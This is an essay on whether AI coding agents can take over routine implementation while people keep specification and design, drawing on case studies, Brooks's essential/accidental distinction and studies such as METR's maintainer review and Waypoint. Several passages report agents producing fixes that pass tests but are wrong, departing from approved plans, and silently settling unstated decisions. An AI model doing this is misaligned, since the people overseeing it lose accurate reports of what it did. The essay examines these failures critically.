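# Can AI coding assistants take over routine software work while people keep specification and design?

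## The proposal and the argument for it

A coding assistant is any AI tool that writes program code. The simplest finish a line while a programmer types, and the most capable take on a whole task and return a finished change to the program. In a common proposal, people decide what a program should do and how to organise it, and AI writes the code. The proposal assumes that software work has a hard part and an easy part, that people can hand over the easy part and check the result, and that they can still do the hard part well after they stop doing the easy part.

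### One task from request to release

Mitchell Hashimoto (2025) documented one such task in full in *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature*. Hashimoto created Ghostty, a terminal emulator (the window in which programmers type commands). A Ghostty update prompt appeared during a live demonstration at an OpenAI keynote, and he wanted to make sure this never happened again.

His first job was the specification, a statement of what a program must do, including in unusual cases. Ghostty should announce updates in a small notice, without opening a window or interrupting the user. The unusual cases included a check that finds no update, a check that fails, and a user who has hidden the title bar where the notice was supposed to go.

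Design means deciding how a program is organised: its parts, their interfaces, its data and its trade-offs. For example, Hashimoto read the documentation of Sparkle, the library Ghostty uses for updates, found that it allowed a custom interface, and chose to build on that. The first version tied information about updates to a single window, and he later decided that it belonged to the whole application.

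The next stage was implementation, the writing and debugging of code that carries out a specification and design. An AI tool drafted the notice, and the draft was good apart from its spacing and colour and a serious bug that made the notice vanish when a window had tabs. The tool failed to fix the bug after several rounds of increasingly specific instructions. Hashimoto could not fix it either, so he changed the plan and put the notice in the bottom corner for those windows. For the update logic, he wrote a file of empty functions with comments and asked the tool to fill them in. The resulting code worked, but he discarded all of it because it combined things he wanted separate. He traced the problem to the data structure between the interface and the logic, a record with many optional fields. He replaced it by hand with a type that is always in exactly one of several named states, then had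 the tool adapt the rest of the code.

Checking means finding out whether code does what was wanted, by review, tests, use or proof. The tool wrote simulations of the different update scenarios, and Hashimoto used them to find several things to improve. After a last manual review, he merged the change into the shared codebase. On most teams, a developer first submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges it. The feature went to a few thousand users of the nightly test version before the next stable release.

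The work took 16 sessions, $15.98 in AI charges and about eight hours of Hashimoto's time over three days. He believes he would have been slower alone, though nobody ran the comparison. He kept the specification, the design and the final check, and the tool wrote much of the code. But he constantly went back and forth between these activities, and he decided some of what he wanted only after seeing something running. He could do this easily because he held the whole task bundle, a set of tasks that one worker does because separating them would be less efficient. If he had written instructions for a stranger, he would have faced a handoff cost, which is the time and errors added when one party specifies work and another does it.

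### Completion tools and coding agents

The term "coding assistant" covers two quite different kinds of tool. Both use a large language model, a program that continues a piece of text. *ACEM* (2026) reports that early assistants handled narrow subtasks such as code completion. A completion tool gives the model the code around the cursor and displays the likely next lines, which the programmer accepts or rejects. Chat assistants also work by continuing text. Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* (2026) that the software formats the exchange as a conversation and resends all of it at every turn, because the model retains nothing between calls.

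A coding agent reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's agent:

1. The agent software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command.
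3. If the model has requested a tool, the software runs it and adds the output to the prompt, whether that is the text of a file or an error message.
4. The software sends the longer prompt to the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request in it.

One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A model can process only so much text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it nears the limit.

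Unlike a completion tool, an agent runs the code. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, calls this the defining capability because a model that receives the error message can try again. The agent repeats this loop until the model stops calling tools, which is weak evidence that the task is finished. In June 2025, Willison described the stopping point as a loosely defined "done" state, after which a skilled person almost always found that the problem was not yet solved to their satisfaction. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but compilers and tests still supply most of the feedback in the loop. An agent can therefore pass every test and still produce the wrong code if the tests leave out something the user wanted.

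The proposal in its current form is mostly about delegation, which means giving an agent a whole task instead of asking for suggestions while writing code. People still design the program and check the result, unlike in "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's 2025 term for prompting a model and forgetting that the code exists.

### Brooks and the hard part of software

The reasoning behind the proposal is forty years old. Fred Brooks, in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), argued that no single development in technology or management promised a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty is the difficulty of working out what the software must be: its data, its algorithms and how they all fit together. Accidental difficulty is the difficulty of expressing this in code and getting a machine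 to run it. ("Accidental" is Aristotle's term for what does not belong to a thing's nature; it has nothing to do with chance.)

Brooks gave four reasons for thinking the conceptual work hard. Programs are complex because programmers merge similar parts into one, so a bigger program has more different parts and more ways for them to interact. Programs must also conform to other systems and human institutions, whose rules are often arbitrary and impossible to deduce from principles. Users keep finding new purposes for successful programs, so the programs keep changing. And software has no natural picture like a floor plan, on which an architect and a client can both spot a missing door. A better programming language removes none of these difficulties. The great advances of the past had reduced the other kind of difficulty. Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with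 at least a fivefold gain in productivity, which came from sparing programmers the details of the machine.

Brooks counted testing the conceptual construct as part of the hard part of building software, and testing whether the code faithfully represents it as part of the easier work. He pointed out that even a perfect mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its specification.

Brooks also considered "automatic programming", the nearest thing in 1986 to a coding agent, which generated a program from a statement of the problem. It worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and known rules determine the method. He found it hard to imagine how the technique could spread to ordinary software. Coding agents now do this every day, so that judgement no longer holds, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

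If *a* is the accidental share of all effort, removing it entirely cuts the time for a job from 1 to 1 − *a*, so productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths. If *a* is one half, productivity can at most double.

Programmers now use the distinction to say which work AI can take over. In a 2026 essay on Brooks, Wes McKinney calls coding agents probably the most powerful tool ever made against accidental complexity, and concludes that design, scope and taste remain scarce. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) similarly leaves requirements, architecture and validation largely to people. Jason Gorman, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that the hard part has always been "knowing exactly what to ask for". In *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, Waldek Mastykarz (2026) gives the example of someone in a large organisation who is asked to add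 a button, and must first find out which team owns that part of the system, what security rules apply and why nobody has added the button already.

McKinney cautions that agents also produce accidental complexity of their own. As his projects approached 100,000 lines, he saw the agents begin to struggle with code that earlier sessions had generated.

Brooks argued that the effort in software work is mainly conceptual, and that better ways of expressing programs would not remove it. His arithmetic does not show whether a machine could do that conceptual work, which leaves a gap in this use of his argument.

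### How much time the division can save

Brooks's calculation supposes that accidental work disappears. A more general formula covers the case where it merely gets faster. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, that implementation takes a share *s* of it, and that AI makes implementation *k* times as fast. Implementation now takes *s*/*k*, everything else still takes 1 − *s*, and so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

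This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents and treats human judgement as the part that more processors cannot speed up.

With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the new time is 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, and the speedup is about 1.37. With a tool that codes a hundred times as fast as a person, the speedup is about 1.42. If coding took no time, it would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A tenfold increase in coding speed therefore achieves most of the possible gain, and increasing it further adds little.

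The value of *s* matters much more, and it is hard to estimate. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, developers estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code and 14% debugging. In the survey behind *Time Warp* (2025), Microsoft developers put coding at about 11% and debugging at about 9%. Brooks's scheduling rule, which James Bennett revives in *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), allowed one sixth of a project for coding.

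| Basis for *s* | *s* | Speedup if *k* = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time Warp*, coding only | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Brooks's scheduling rule | 0.17 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| *Time Warp*, coding and debugging | 0.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Worked example | 0.30 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| *Developers' Experience*, coding and debugging | 0.43 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| Brooks's threshold for a tenfold gain | 0.90 | 5.26 | 10 |

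Both surveys rely on developers' own estimates, and they divide the week into different activities. A larger uncertainty is whether to count reading code as work an agent can take over. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study that observed 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. If an agent can do that reading for people, *s* is far higher than any survey of "coding" suggests, but the time still counts as human work if people must understand the code to judge it.

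Bennett accepts Brooks's argument and expects the ceiling to keep gains small. In many mature fields, he would be surprised if removing all remaining accidental difficulty even doubled productivity. Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) report a similar limit from experience at Microsoft in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, where even a tenfold improvement in coding alone brings only modest gains across the whole process from choosing a feature to running it.

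But the formula assumes that the rest of the work takes the same amount of time, and AI can shorten or lengthen it. With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the speedup rises from 1.37 to 2.63 if AI also halves the time that everything else takes. The gain disappears if reviewing unfamiliar code and repairing misunderstandings make everything else take 39% longer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) works through a similar example for chip design and argues that faster coding alone doesn't imply an equally large overall speedup, but that AI could still bring broad gains if it also helps with specification and checking. Pavlenko and colleagues are attempting this, so far for tasks with a goal that software can measure, such as the speed of a database query.

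Real projects also don't run as a single queue. Code that is ready on Monday saves no time if the reviewer isn't free until Thursday. A team may also use the time it saves to do more routine work, which this formula does not count. Teams' actual gains have to be measured.

### Luu's objection

Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), thinks Brooks badly misjudged how much of programming work is accidental. Setting a limit on future gains requires knowing that share, and Luu argues that nobody can know it, because the worst accidental difficulties stop people from even attempting a problem. One of Luu's examples is an ordinary query over a company's performance data, which used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes. By Luu's estimate, the same query in 1986 would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, of which the manufacturer made only 27, so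 no programmer of the time would have considered it a task. Even with modern tools, Luu reckons, essential complexity made up no more than 1% of the work. At 1%, removing all the accidental work would give a hundredfold gain.

The objection has some historical support. Shortly before scripting languages spread, Brooks wrote that programming languages had already delivered their largest gains. More than a decade later, the 5,000 people building Windows 2000 could merge only about 100 changes on a good day, largely because their version control (the software that tracks and combines changes) could not handle a project of that size. Better tools later solved this problem.

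Brooks can be defended on several points. His main claim was about what one invention could do in a decade, while Luu's gains come from many inventions over more than three decades. In 1995 Brooks wrote that a tenfold gain over forty years would be "hardly magical". Luu replies that this is inconsistent, since in the same year Brooks put the accidental share of the work at "about half or less", which limits the gain to a factor of two. But that limit applies only to gains from reducing accidental difficulty. Brooks also recommended ways to reduce essential difficulty, above all using software that others have already built, and much of what made Luu's tasks quick was free libraries for searching text and drawing charts. Luu answers that no clear line separates a library from a language feature. That is a fair point, but it weakens the distinction between accidental and essential difficulty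 more than Brooks's forecast.

Luu's examples also require almost no specification work, because an engineer who wants an answer from a set of logs already knows the question. Brooks had in mind products for clients who, as he put it, do not know what they want. The accidental share of the work probably varies enormously between these two kinds of project, so a single figure for all software may not mean much. Brooks called the fraction a question of fact that measurement could settle.

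Luu's objection partly supports the proposal to divide the work, because the more of the work is accidental, the more there is to hand over. But if competent people cannot agree on which work is accidental, they will also struggle to say what to hand over. In Hashimoto's task, the choice between optional fields and named states looks like a coding detail, but it was the reason a whole batch of working code was no good.

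### Four tests of safety

A saving of time is worth little if the software is wrong, or if nobody can tell. The division of labour is safe if it passes four tests:

1. The code does what was wanted. This asks for more than agreement with the written specification, which may itself be mistaken or silent on the case that matters.
2. People or tools catch failures before they do harm. No method finds every fault, so much depends on what happens next. Ghostty's update notice reached volunteers on the test version first, where a fault would have been a nuisance; a fault in a payment system could cost money within minutes.
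3. People remain able to judge the code. Hashimoto's rule was to take out any fix that he did not understand, even if it worked. Teams that drop the rule build up comprehension debt, the gap between what a team understands of its code and what it needs to understand to maintain it.
4. New people keep acquiring that ability. Hashimoto rejected working code because experience had taught him what a bad data structure does to everything around it, and he had gained that experience before agents existed. A team can pass the other three tests for years on the strength of people who learned the trade by writing code themselves, and fail this one only when they leave.

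## Whether a specification can be finished before the code is written

The simplest way to divide the work is for people to finish the specification before an agent writes the code. Hashimoto instead revised his design as he saw early versions of the code. Several computer scientists argued in the 1980s that software projects always go this way, because people find out during coding what the specification should have contained.

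### What people learn by writing the code

Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two reasons why these activities must overlap. First, the available technology sometimes cannot do what the specification requires, so the specification has to change. For example, a programmer who stores a stack in a fixed-size array gives the stack a maximum depth that nobody specified. Second, a way of building a feature sometimes suggests a better feature. If a programmer builds an editor's search command on an existing pattern-matching routine, wildcard searches take almost no extra work, and it makes sense to add them to the specification.

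Their main example was a machine that sorts packages. Each package carries a destination code and slides down a network of pipes, while a controller sets two-position switches to steer it into the right bin. The obvious specification is that every package reaches its own bin. But packages slide at different speeds, so one can catch up with another and leave the controller no time to move a switch between them. No program can meet that specification with this machinery, so somebody has to decide what should happen to a package in the wrong bin. That question hardly arises until one thinks about how the switches work.

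A better analyst would probably have studied this machine's switches before writing the specification, but that would just have moved some of the implementation work into the specification phase.

*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) lists seven reasons why no project proceeds in an orderly way from requirements to code. Clients do not know exactly what they want and cannot tell developers everything they do know. Many of the facts that a design depends on emerge only during implementation, and some of them invalidate the design. Even with all the facts, people cannot take in so much detail without making mistakes. The outside world changes during the project. The other reasons are human error, designers' attachment to earlier ideas, and the reuse of software written for another purpose.

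AI plausibly reduces some of these problems, because an agent can search a large codebase for relevant details much faster than a person can. But it doesn't help when a client hasn't decided what they want or a tax rule changes during the project.

Parnas and Clements recommended "faking" the rational process by writing the documents that an ideal project would have produced, marking the gaps, and correcting every affected document whenever coding reveals a mistake. They also recorded the alternatives they had rejected and their reasons. One of their examples, a requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software, was still helping testers choose tests years after the software entered service. A specification can therefore be complete, accurate, and useful at the end of a project, but it reaches that state through revision during coding.

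Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory, and that code and documents are secondary. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. This knowledge matters most when a program changes, because there are usually many correct ways to make a change and only some fit the existing structure.

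Naur's main evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Group A wrote it, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and group A's personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The design already had facilities that made these patches unnecessary, and the documentation discussed them at length. Group A spotted the problem instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later maintained the compiler without group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

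If Naur is right, a specification cannot contain everything its author knows, and the author will know more after building the program. He also thought that people build a theory in no particular order, so no method that prescribes an order can be the right one.

Two cases from industry are weak evidence for a claim about all programming. Naur's strongest claim, that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, depends on a philosophical argument that no set of rules can capture how people recognise similarities. Language models do not work from written rules, so this argument does not show that a model could never pick up the theory from the code. But an agent usually starts a task with only text, as group B would have done without the advice.

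### When a specification turns into code

Another argument concerns precision, and it would apply even if people could foresee everything. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Edsger Dijkstra argued that instructing computers in ordinary language would make the machine's job much harder. He doubted that it would make the human's job easier, because changing the interface between two parties can increase the work on both sides. Formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude most kinds of nonsense. He wrote that ordinary language feels natural because it lets people easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

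Gabriella Gonzalez applied the argument to coding agents in a blog post, Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). Her example was Symphony, OpenAI's system for watching a project's task list and starting a coding agent on each open task. OpenAI published Symphony mainly as a specification, along with an implementation in the language Elixir. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, call it a definition of the problem and the intended solution. Gonzalez points out that much of the document is code in all but name. It contains lists of data fields with their types, pseudocode for starting the service, and a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task:

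delay = min(10,000 × 2^(*attempt* − 1), maximum)

The result is in milliseconds, so the wait is 10 seconds before the first retry, 20 before the second, and so on up to a default maximum of five minutes. A programmer could paste this into a program almost unchanged. The whole document is about a sixth as long as the Elixir implementation.

Gonzalez then followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony from the specification in Haskell. The result had several bugs. After she prompted Claude to fix them, the program ran without error messages but made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty code repository. She adds that YAML, a common format for configuration files, has a very detailed specification and a test suite, yet most programs that read YAML still do not fully conform to the specification.

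This was a single attempt with one agent in early 2026. OpenAI reported that Codex had also built versions in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. Gonzalez's failure could have come from a gap in the specification or from the agent not following it, and her test does not show which. The YAML example suggests that even a good specification does not guarantee a faithful implementation, whoever writes the code.

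The argument is right about a specification that determines a program completely. Such a specification contains every decision in the code, so writing it cannot be much easier than programming. But delegation doesn't require a complete specification. An agent can safely make the remaining choices if the client would accept every program that satisfies the specification. For example, a specification for sorting can require, in one sentence, that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Dozens of algorithms satisfy this requirement, and all of them are acceptable unless speed or memory matters.

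Two recent projects use this freedom. In *Djinnlang* (2026), people write a formal specification, and an ordinary coding agent, free to choose any implementation, edits the code until an automatic verifier accepts it. People still have to write with a programmer's precision, as Dijkstra would have expected, and the proof covers only what they wrote down. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) uses a plain English specification instead. A language model wrote the 926-word specification, Claude Code built a small coding agent from it, and that agent then built another from the same text. This probably worked partly because coding agents are a familiar kind of program, so the model could supply a lot that the specification left out.

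Symphony's specification also leaves some choices open on purpose. It does not prescribe a dashboard or a single policy on which agent actions need a person's approval. A bad approval policy can do harm, but implementers are expected to record their choice, so someone has to think about it, which makes this gap less dangerous than one nobody has noticed.

### Letting customers cancel an order

Suppose that an online shop asks an agent to "let customers cancel an order". The shop takes payment through an outside provider and sends new orders to its warehouse once an hour. The request leaves at least these decisions open:

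| Decision | When it comes up | What a bad choice could do |
|---|---|---|
| How late can a customer cancel? | Before coding | Refund parcels already on their way |
| Can customers cancel single items? | Before coding | Force them to cancel everything and reorder |
| Who pays the delivery fee, and can the customer reuse a discount code? | Before coding | Cost the shop money or annoy customers |
| Do sales reports include cancelled orders? | On reading the code that uses order records | Overstate revenue |
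| What if the warehouse already has the order? | On finding the hourly transfer | Give the customer both the goods and a refund |
| What if the refund fails? | On reading the payment provider's documentation | Leave the customer with no goods and no money |
| What if the customer cancels just as the warehouse ships? | On writing the code that updates the order | Leave the shop and the warehouse with different records |

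A careful person could settle the first three by thought alone, but the others depend on how this shop's software works. Suppose the manager decides that customers can cancel until packing starts. The shop's software records when it sent the order, but not when packing starts. Either the rule has to change to "until the order goes to the warehouse", or somebody has to build a new connection to the warehouse. As with the package sorter, the machinery cannot do what the specification requires. Conversely, if the payment provider's refund function accepts partial amounts, cancelling single items becomes much easier to offer, and the manager may want to add it.

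Suppose the agent settles all this without mentioning it. It allows customers to cancel any order whose status is not "shipped", changes the status to "cancelled" and refunds the card. It also writes tests, which pass because they contain the same assumption. At 10:20 a customer cancels an order that went to the warehouse at 10:00, and the warehouse ships it anyway. The shop may find out weeks later, when the stock does not match the accounts, and nobody will remember the decision because the agent made it.

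Human programmers also make choices without telling anyone. Parnas and Clements complained that most requirements documents leave the programmer to decide what happens after a partial failure. But a programmer who comes across the hourly transfer can question it and call the warehouse. If an agent writes the code, a person can do so only if the agent reports what it found or somebody reads the code closely enough to notice the transfer.

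Even when an agent guesses well, the risk of a bad choice grows with the number of decisions left open. If a request leaves ten important decisions open and the agent has an independent 90% chance of making an acceptable choice on each, the chance that all ten are acceptable is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% per decision, it is about 90%. If the developer settles five of the ten correctly and the agent guesses the rest at 90%, it is about 59%. Real decisions are not independent, and the percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to ask about even a few of the open decisions.

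### Writing a specification or a plan first

Specification-driven development tries to expose these decisions in documents before the agent writes any code. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, describe how this works in Kiro, a tool from Amazon, and in GitHub's Spec Kit:

1. The agent expands the request into a specification, which the developer reviews.
2. The agent writes a technical plan for building it, and the developer reviews that.
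3. The agent divides the plan into a list of tasks for another review.
4. The agent writes the code.

In the order example, a good draft specification would mention the deadline and the delivery fee. The hourly transfer would probably come up in the technical plan, if the agent happened to read the right file. By then the developer would already have approved the rule about packing. The sequence therefore works only if people go back and correct the specification, as Parnas and Clements recommended.

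Plan mode, which Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have, is a lighter version of the same idea. The agent explores the codebase without changing it, then writes a plan describing which files it would change and how. The developer can ask for revisions, and the agent starts coding after the developer approves. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs, in which suitable plans helped agents resolve issues and poor plans were worse than no plan. Agents also frequently departed from their plans.

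A person's approval may not show that a plan is sound either. Five of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans that they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result later or could undo it. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter. Some facts were also missing from the material the agent could read. One plan left out a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki, and another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

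### Putting open decisions to the developer

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, tried to make the decisions harder to overlook. In their tool, Aporia, which works inside a code editor, the developer types a goal and one agent generates yes-or-no questions about how the feature should behave, with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. For the shop, a useful question would be "Can customers cancel after the order has gone to the warehouse?" The answers go into a list that the developer can edit, and a second agent turns each one into tests. When the developer is satisfied, a third agent writes the code and runs the tests.

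The researchers tested Aporia on 14 people: six professional engineers, six graduate students and two undergraduates. Each participant added two features to a web application for managing conference papers, one with Aporia and the other with Claude Code, and had 25 minutes for each. The order varied, and both tools used the same underlying model. Afterwards, participants described from memory the rules their software followed, such as which users could see which parts of a paper, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code.

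With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules that participants described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Participants described about 11 rules per session, so they held roughly 0.5 mistaken beliefs per session with Aporia and 1.3 with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF of any paper. Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and 13.5 times as many in response to a question, which is expected because Aporia is designed to ask questions. They left fewer rules undescribed with Aporia, 1.7 per session compared with 2.6, but this difference was not statistically significant.

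Participants did not always think about the questions. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, and most did not always look at the tests that Aporia wrote. A tool can also fail to ask the most important question, which Kasibatla and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem. They deliberately chose tasks that involve many decisions, and do not claim that the method suits bug fixes or other well-defined jobs.

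Aporia also collects most decisions before the agent writes any code, so it has the same timing problem as any other specification. Three participants had trouble changing direction halfway, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent. Kasibatla and colleagues propose that later versions help people reconsider decisions during the work.

Felder and colleagues' tool, Waypoint, starts from a plan instead of a series of questions. The agent has to list its assumptions and label each one as based on evidence in the codebase, based on a named outside source, to be tested later, or unsupported. The plan also shows the important decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected, and the conditions for calling each phase finished. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a condition, then send the plan back for revision. In the shop's case, "no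 order leaves the warehouse after a cancellation" would appear as an unsupported assumption, and a manager could reject it without reading any code.

Sixteen people, mostly developers and students, planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager. Each used Waypoint for one and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. One feature was a recoverable delete. Like the order example, it requires someone to decide details such as how deletion affects search results and how long deleted items stay recoverable. Participants stopped once they had approved a plan, and agents then implemented all 32 plans without supervision.

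| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Participants' requirements that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Average time for the agent to implement the plan | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |

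Participants felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the codebase and the plan. A later section covers experiments on understanding in more detail.

The difference in how closely agents followed the plans is also smaller than it looks. Of the seven requirements that agents ignored in the ordinary plan mode, six concerned tests, final checks or working in small stages, and only one concerned the program's structure. With Waypoint, agents failed to carry out two requirements, one of which was a screen for restoring deleted items. Waypoint also gives the agent extra instructions to verify its work during coding, so the better plan is not the only possible cause of the difference.

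For comparison, Felder and colleagues also ran the agents 16 times with no plan. Every one of these runs passed all the tests for what the original request required, as did all 32 runs with a plan. Both requests were clear and fairly detailed, and the agents did not need help with what was already in them. The planning sessions were useful for settling what the requests had left out. One participant, for example, decided to keep deleted items for 30 days and show how many days remained. However, the tests had large gaps. One run passed all of them after building only the server side and omitting the planned web and mobile changes.

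### Smaller specifications and cheap prototypes

Another practical answer is to specify only the next change. The shop could begin by letting customers cancel unpaid orders, which involves no refund and perhaps no warehouse. Next it could add paid orders still waiting for the hourly transfer, and only then consider orders in the warehouse. Each specification is short, and its author has already seen the previous version running. Three practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues worked in small increments with tests because they did not trust an approved plan to produce the right code. However, an early choice may not suit a later step. If the first version deletes unpaid orders outright, the second may need a different way of storing cancellations. An agent can make such a change quickly, but somebody still has to recognise that the old structure no longer fits, as Hashimoto did with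 his optional fields.

Advocates of coding agents can even accept everything that Swartout, Balzer and Parnas said, and argue that if people learn what they want only by building, faster coding lets them learn sooner. People can ask for a rough version, try it, throw it away and write a better specification. It was reasonable to think hard first in 1986, when building a version to learn from could take months of work, but now it may take an afternoon.

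Berry and Wing (1984) compared two successful methods, writing a specification before implementing and building a prototype before implementing. They suggested that both work because the implementation is then the second time people think carefully about the problem. On this view, a prototype can replace a written specification only if people think carefully about it, which does not happen when an agent builds it in an hour and a manager glances at it for a minute.

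Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe fast prototyping at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting its agents well. Engineers file speculative tasks for agents, with almost no effort of their own, and discard any results they do not like. A product manager or designer can request a feature and get back a video of it running in the real product. When engineers handed over whole tasks, however, they lost the chance to correct an agent partway through, and the result was sometimes not at all what they wanted. For ambiguous problems and work that needs strong judgement, they still work with an agent directly, steering it as it goes.

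This reply is convincing for decisions that people can see on a screen. If the shop lets ten customers try a rough cancel button, it may learn within a day that most of them want to remove one item and keep the rest. But the prototype probably uses a pretend payment service in which refunds never fail, and it has no connection to the warehouse. It would seem to work perfectly, and the customers testing it would not discover the problem with the order that went to the warehouse at 10:00. To find that problem, somebody has to connect the prototype to the real systems, or the agent has to list its assumptions about them and show the list to someone who knows the warehouse.

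Rapid alternation also requires people to be available at every turn. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that most engineers could comfortably supervise three to five agent sessions at a time before they began to forget which session was doing what.

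## How well coding agents carry out the work they are given

A specification helps only if the agent builds what it describes. The easiest check is to run tests. A stricter one is to ask the project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter its code, whether they would merge the result. The slowest is to keep changing the code and see whether it stays easy to change. Agents do well on tests, less well with maintainers, and worst when they have to keep building on their own work.

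### Code that passes its tests and fails review

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, and automated tests check whether its fix works. In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of how many of the agents' fixes the projects' maintainers would accept.

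METR hired four maintainers from three projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Five models wrote the pull requests, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the second half of 2025. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good fixes, and found that they had done so on only one of 27 problems.

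Maintainers do not always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

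Some of these fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem even though they passed the tests. These problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing fixes to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became working but poorly written fixes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

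METR stresses that the agents had one attempt each. A human contributor would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments, so the study does not show that agents cannot meet the standard. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. However, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The tasks were also small, with the human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

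A fix that needs one round of comments may still be well worth having. But a person has to write those comments, and a faster agent does not shorten that work.

### Newer models and stricter standards

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a test around the same question. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers turned their standards into grading rules. A solution scores zero if it breaks any "blocker", a rule whose violation would stop a merge. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rules it satisfies. The rules cover more than the code's behaviour. For example, a change must not touch unrelated files, and the agent's own tests must fail on the old code, because a test that passes both before and after a fix doesn't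 show that the fix worked.

One task asks the agent to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users see the same text, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the attempt scored zero. A single review comment would probably have fixed the problem, so the zero overstates its practical seriousness, as METR's one-attempt rule also does for failures.

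In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on a revised version, 1.1. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks and stricter rules about correctness and design, and the same two models' scores fell to 45.5% and 42.8%.

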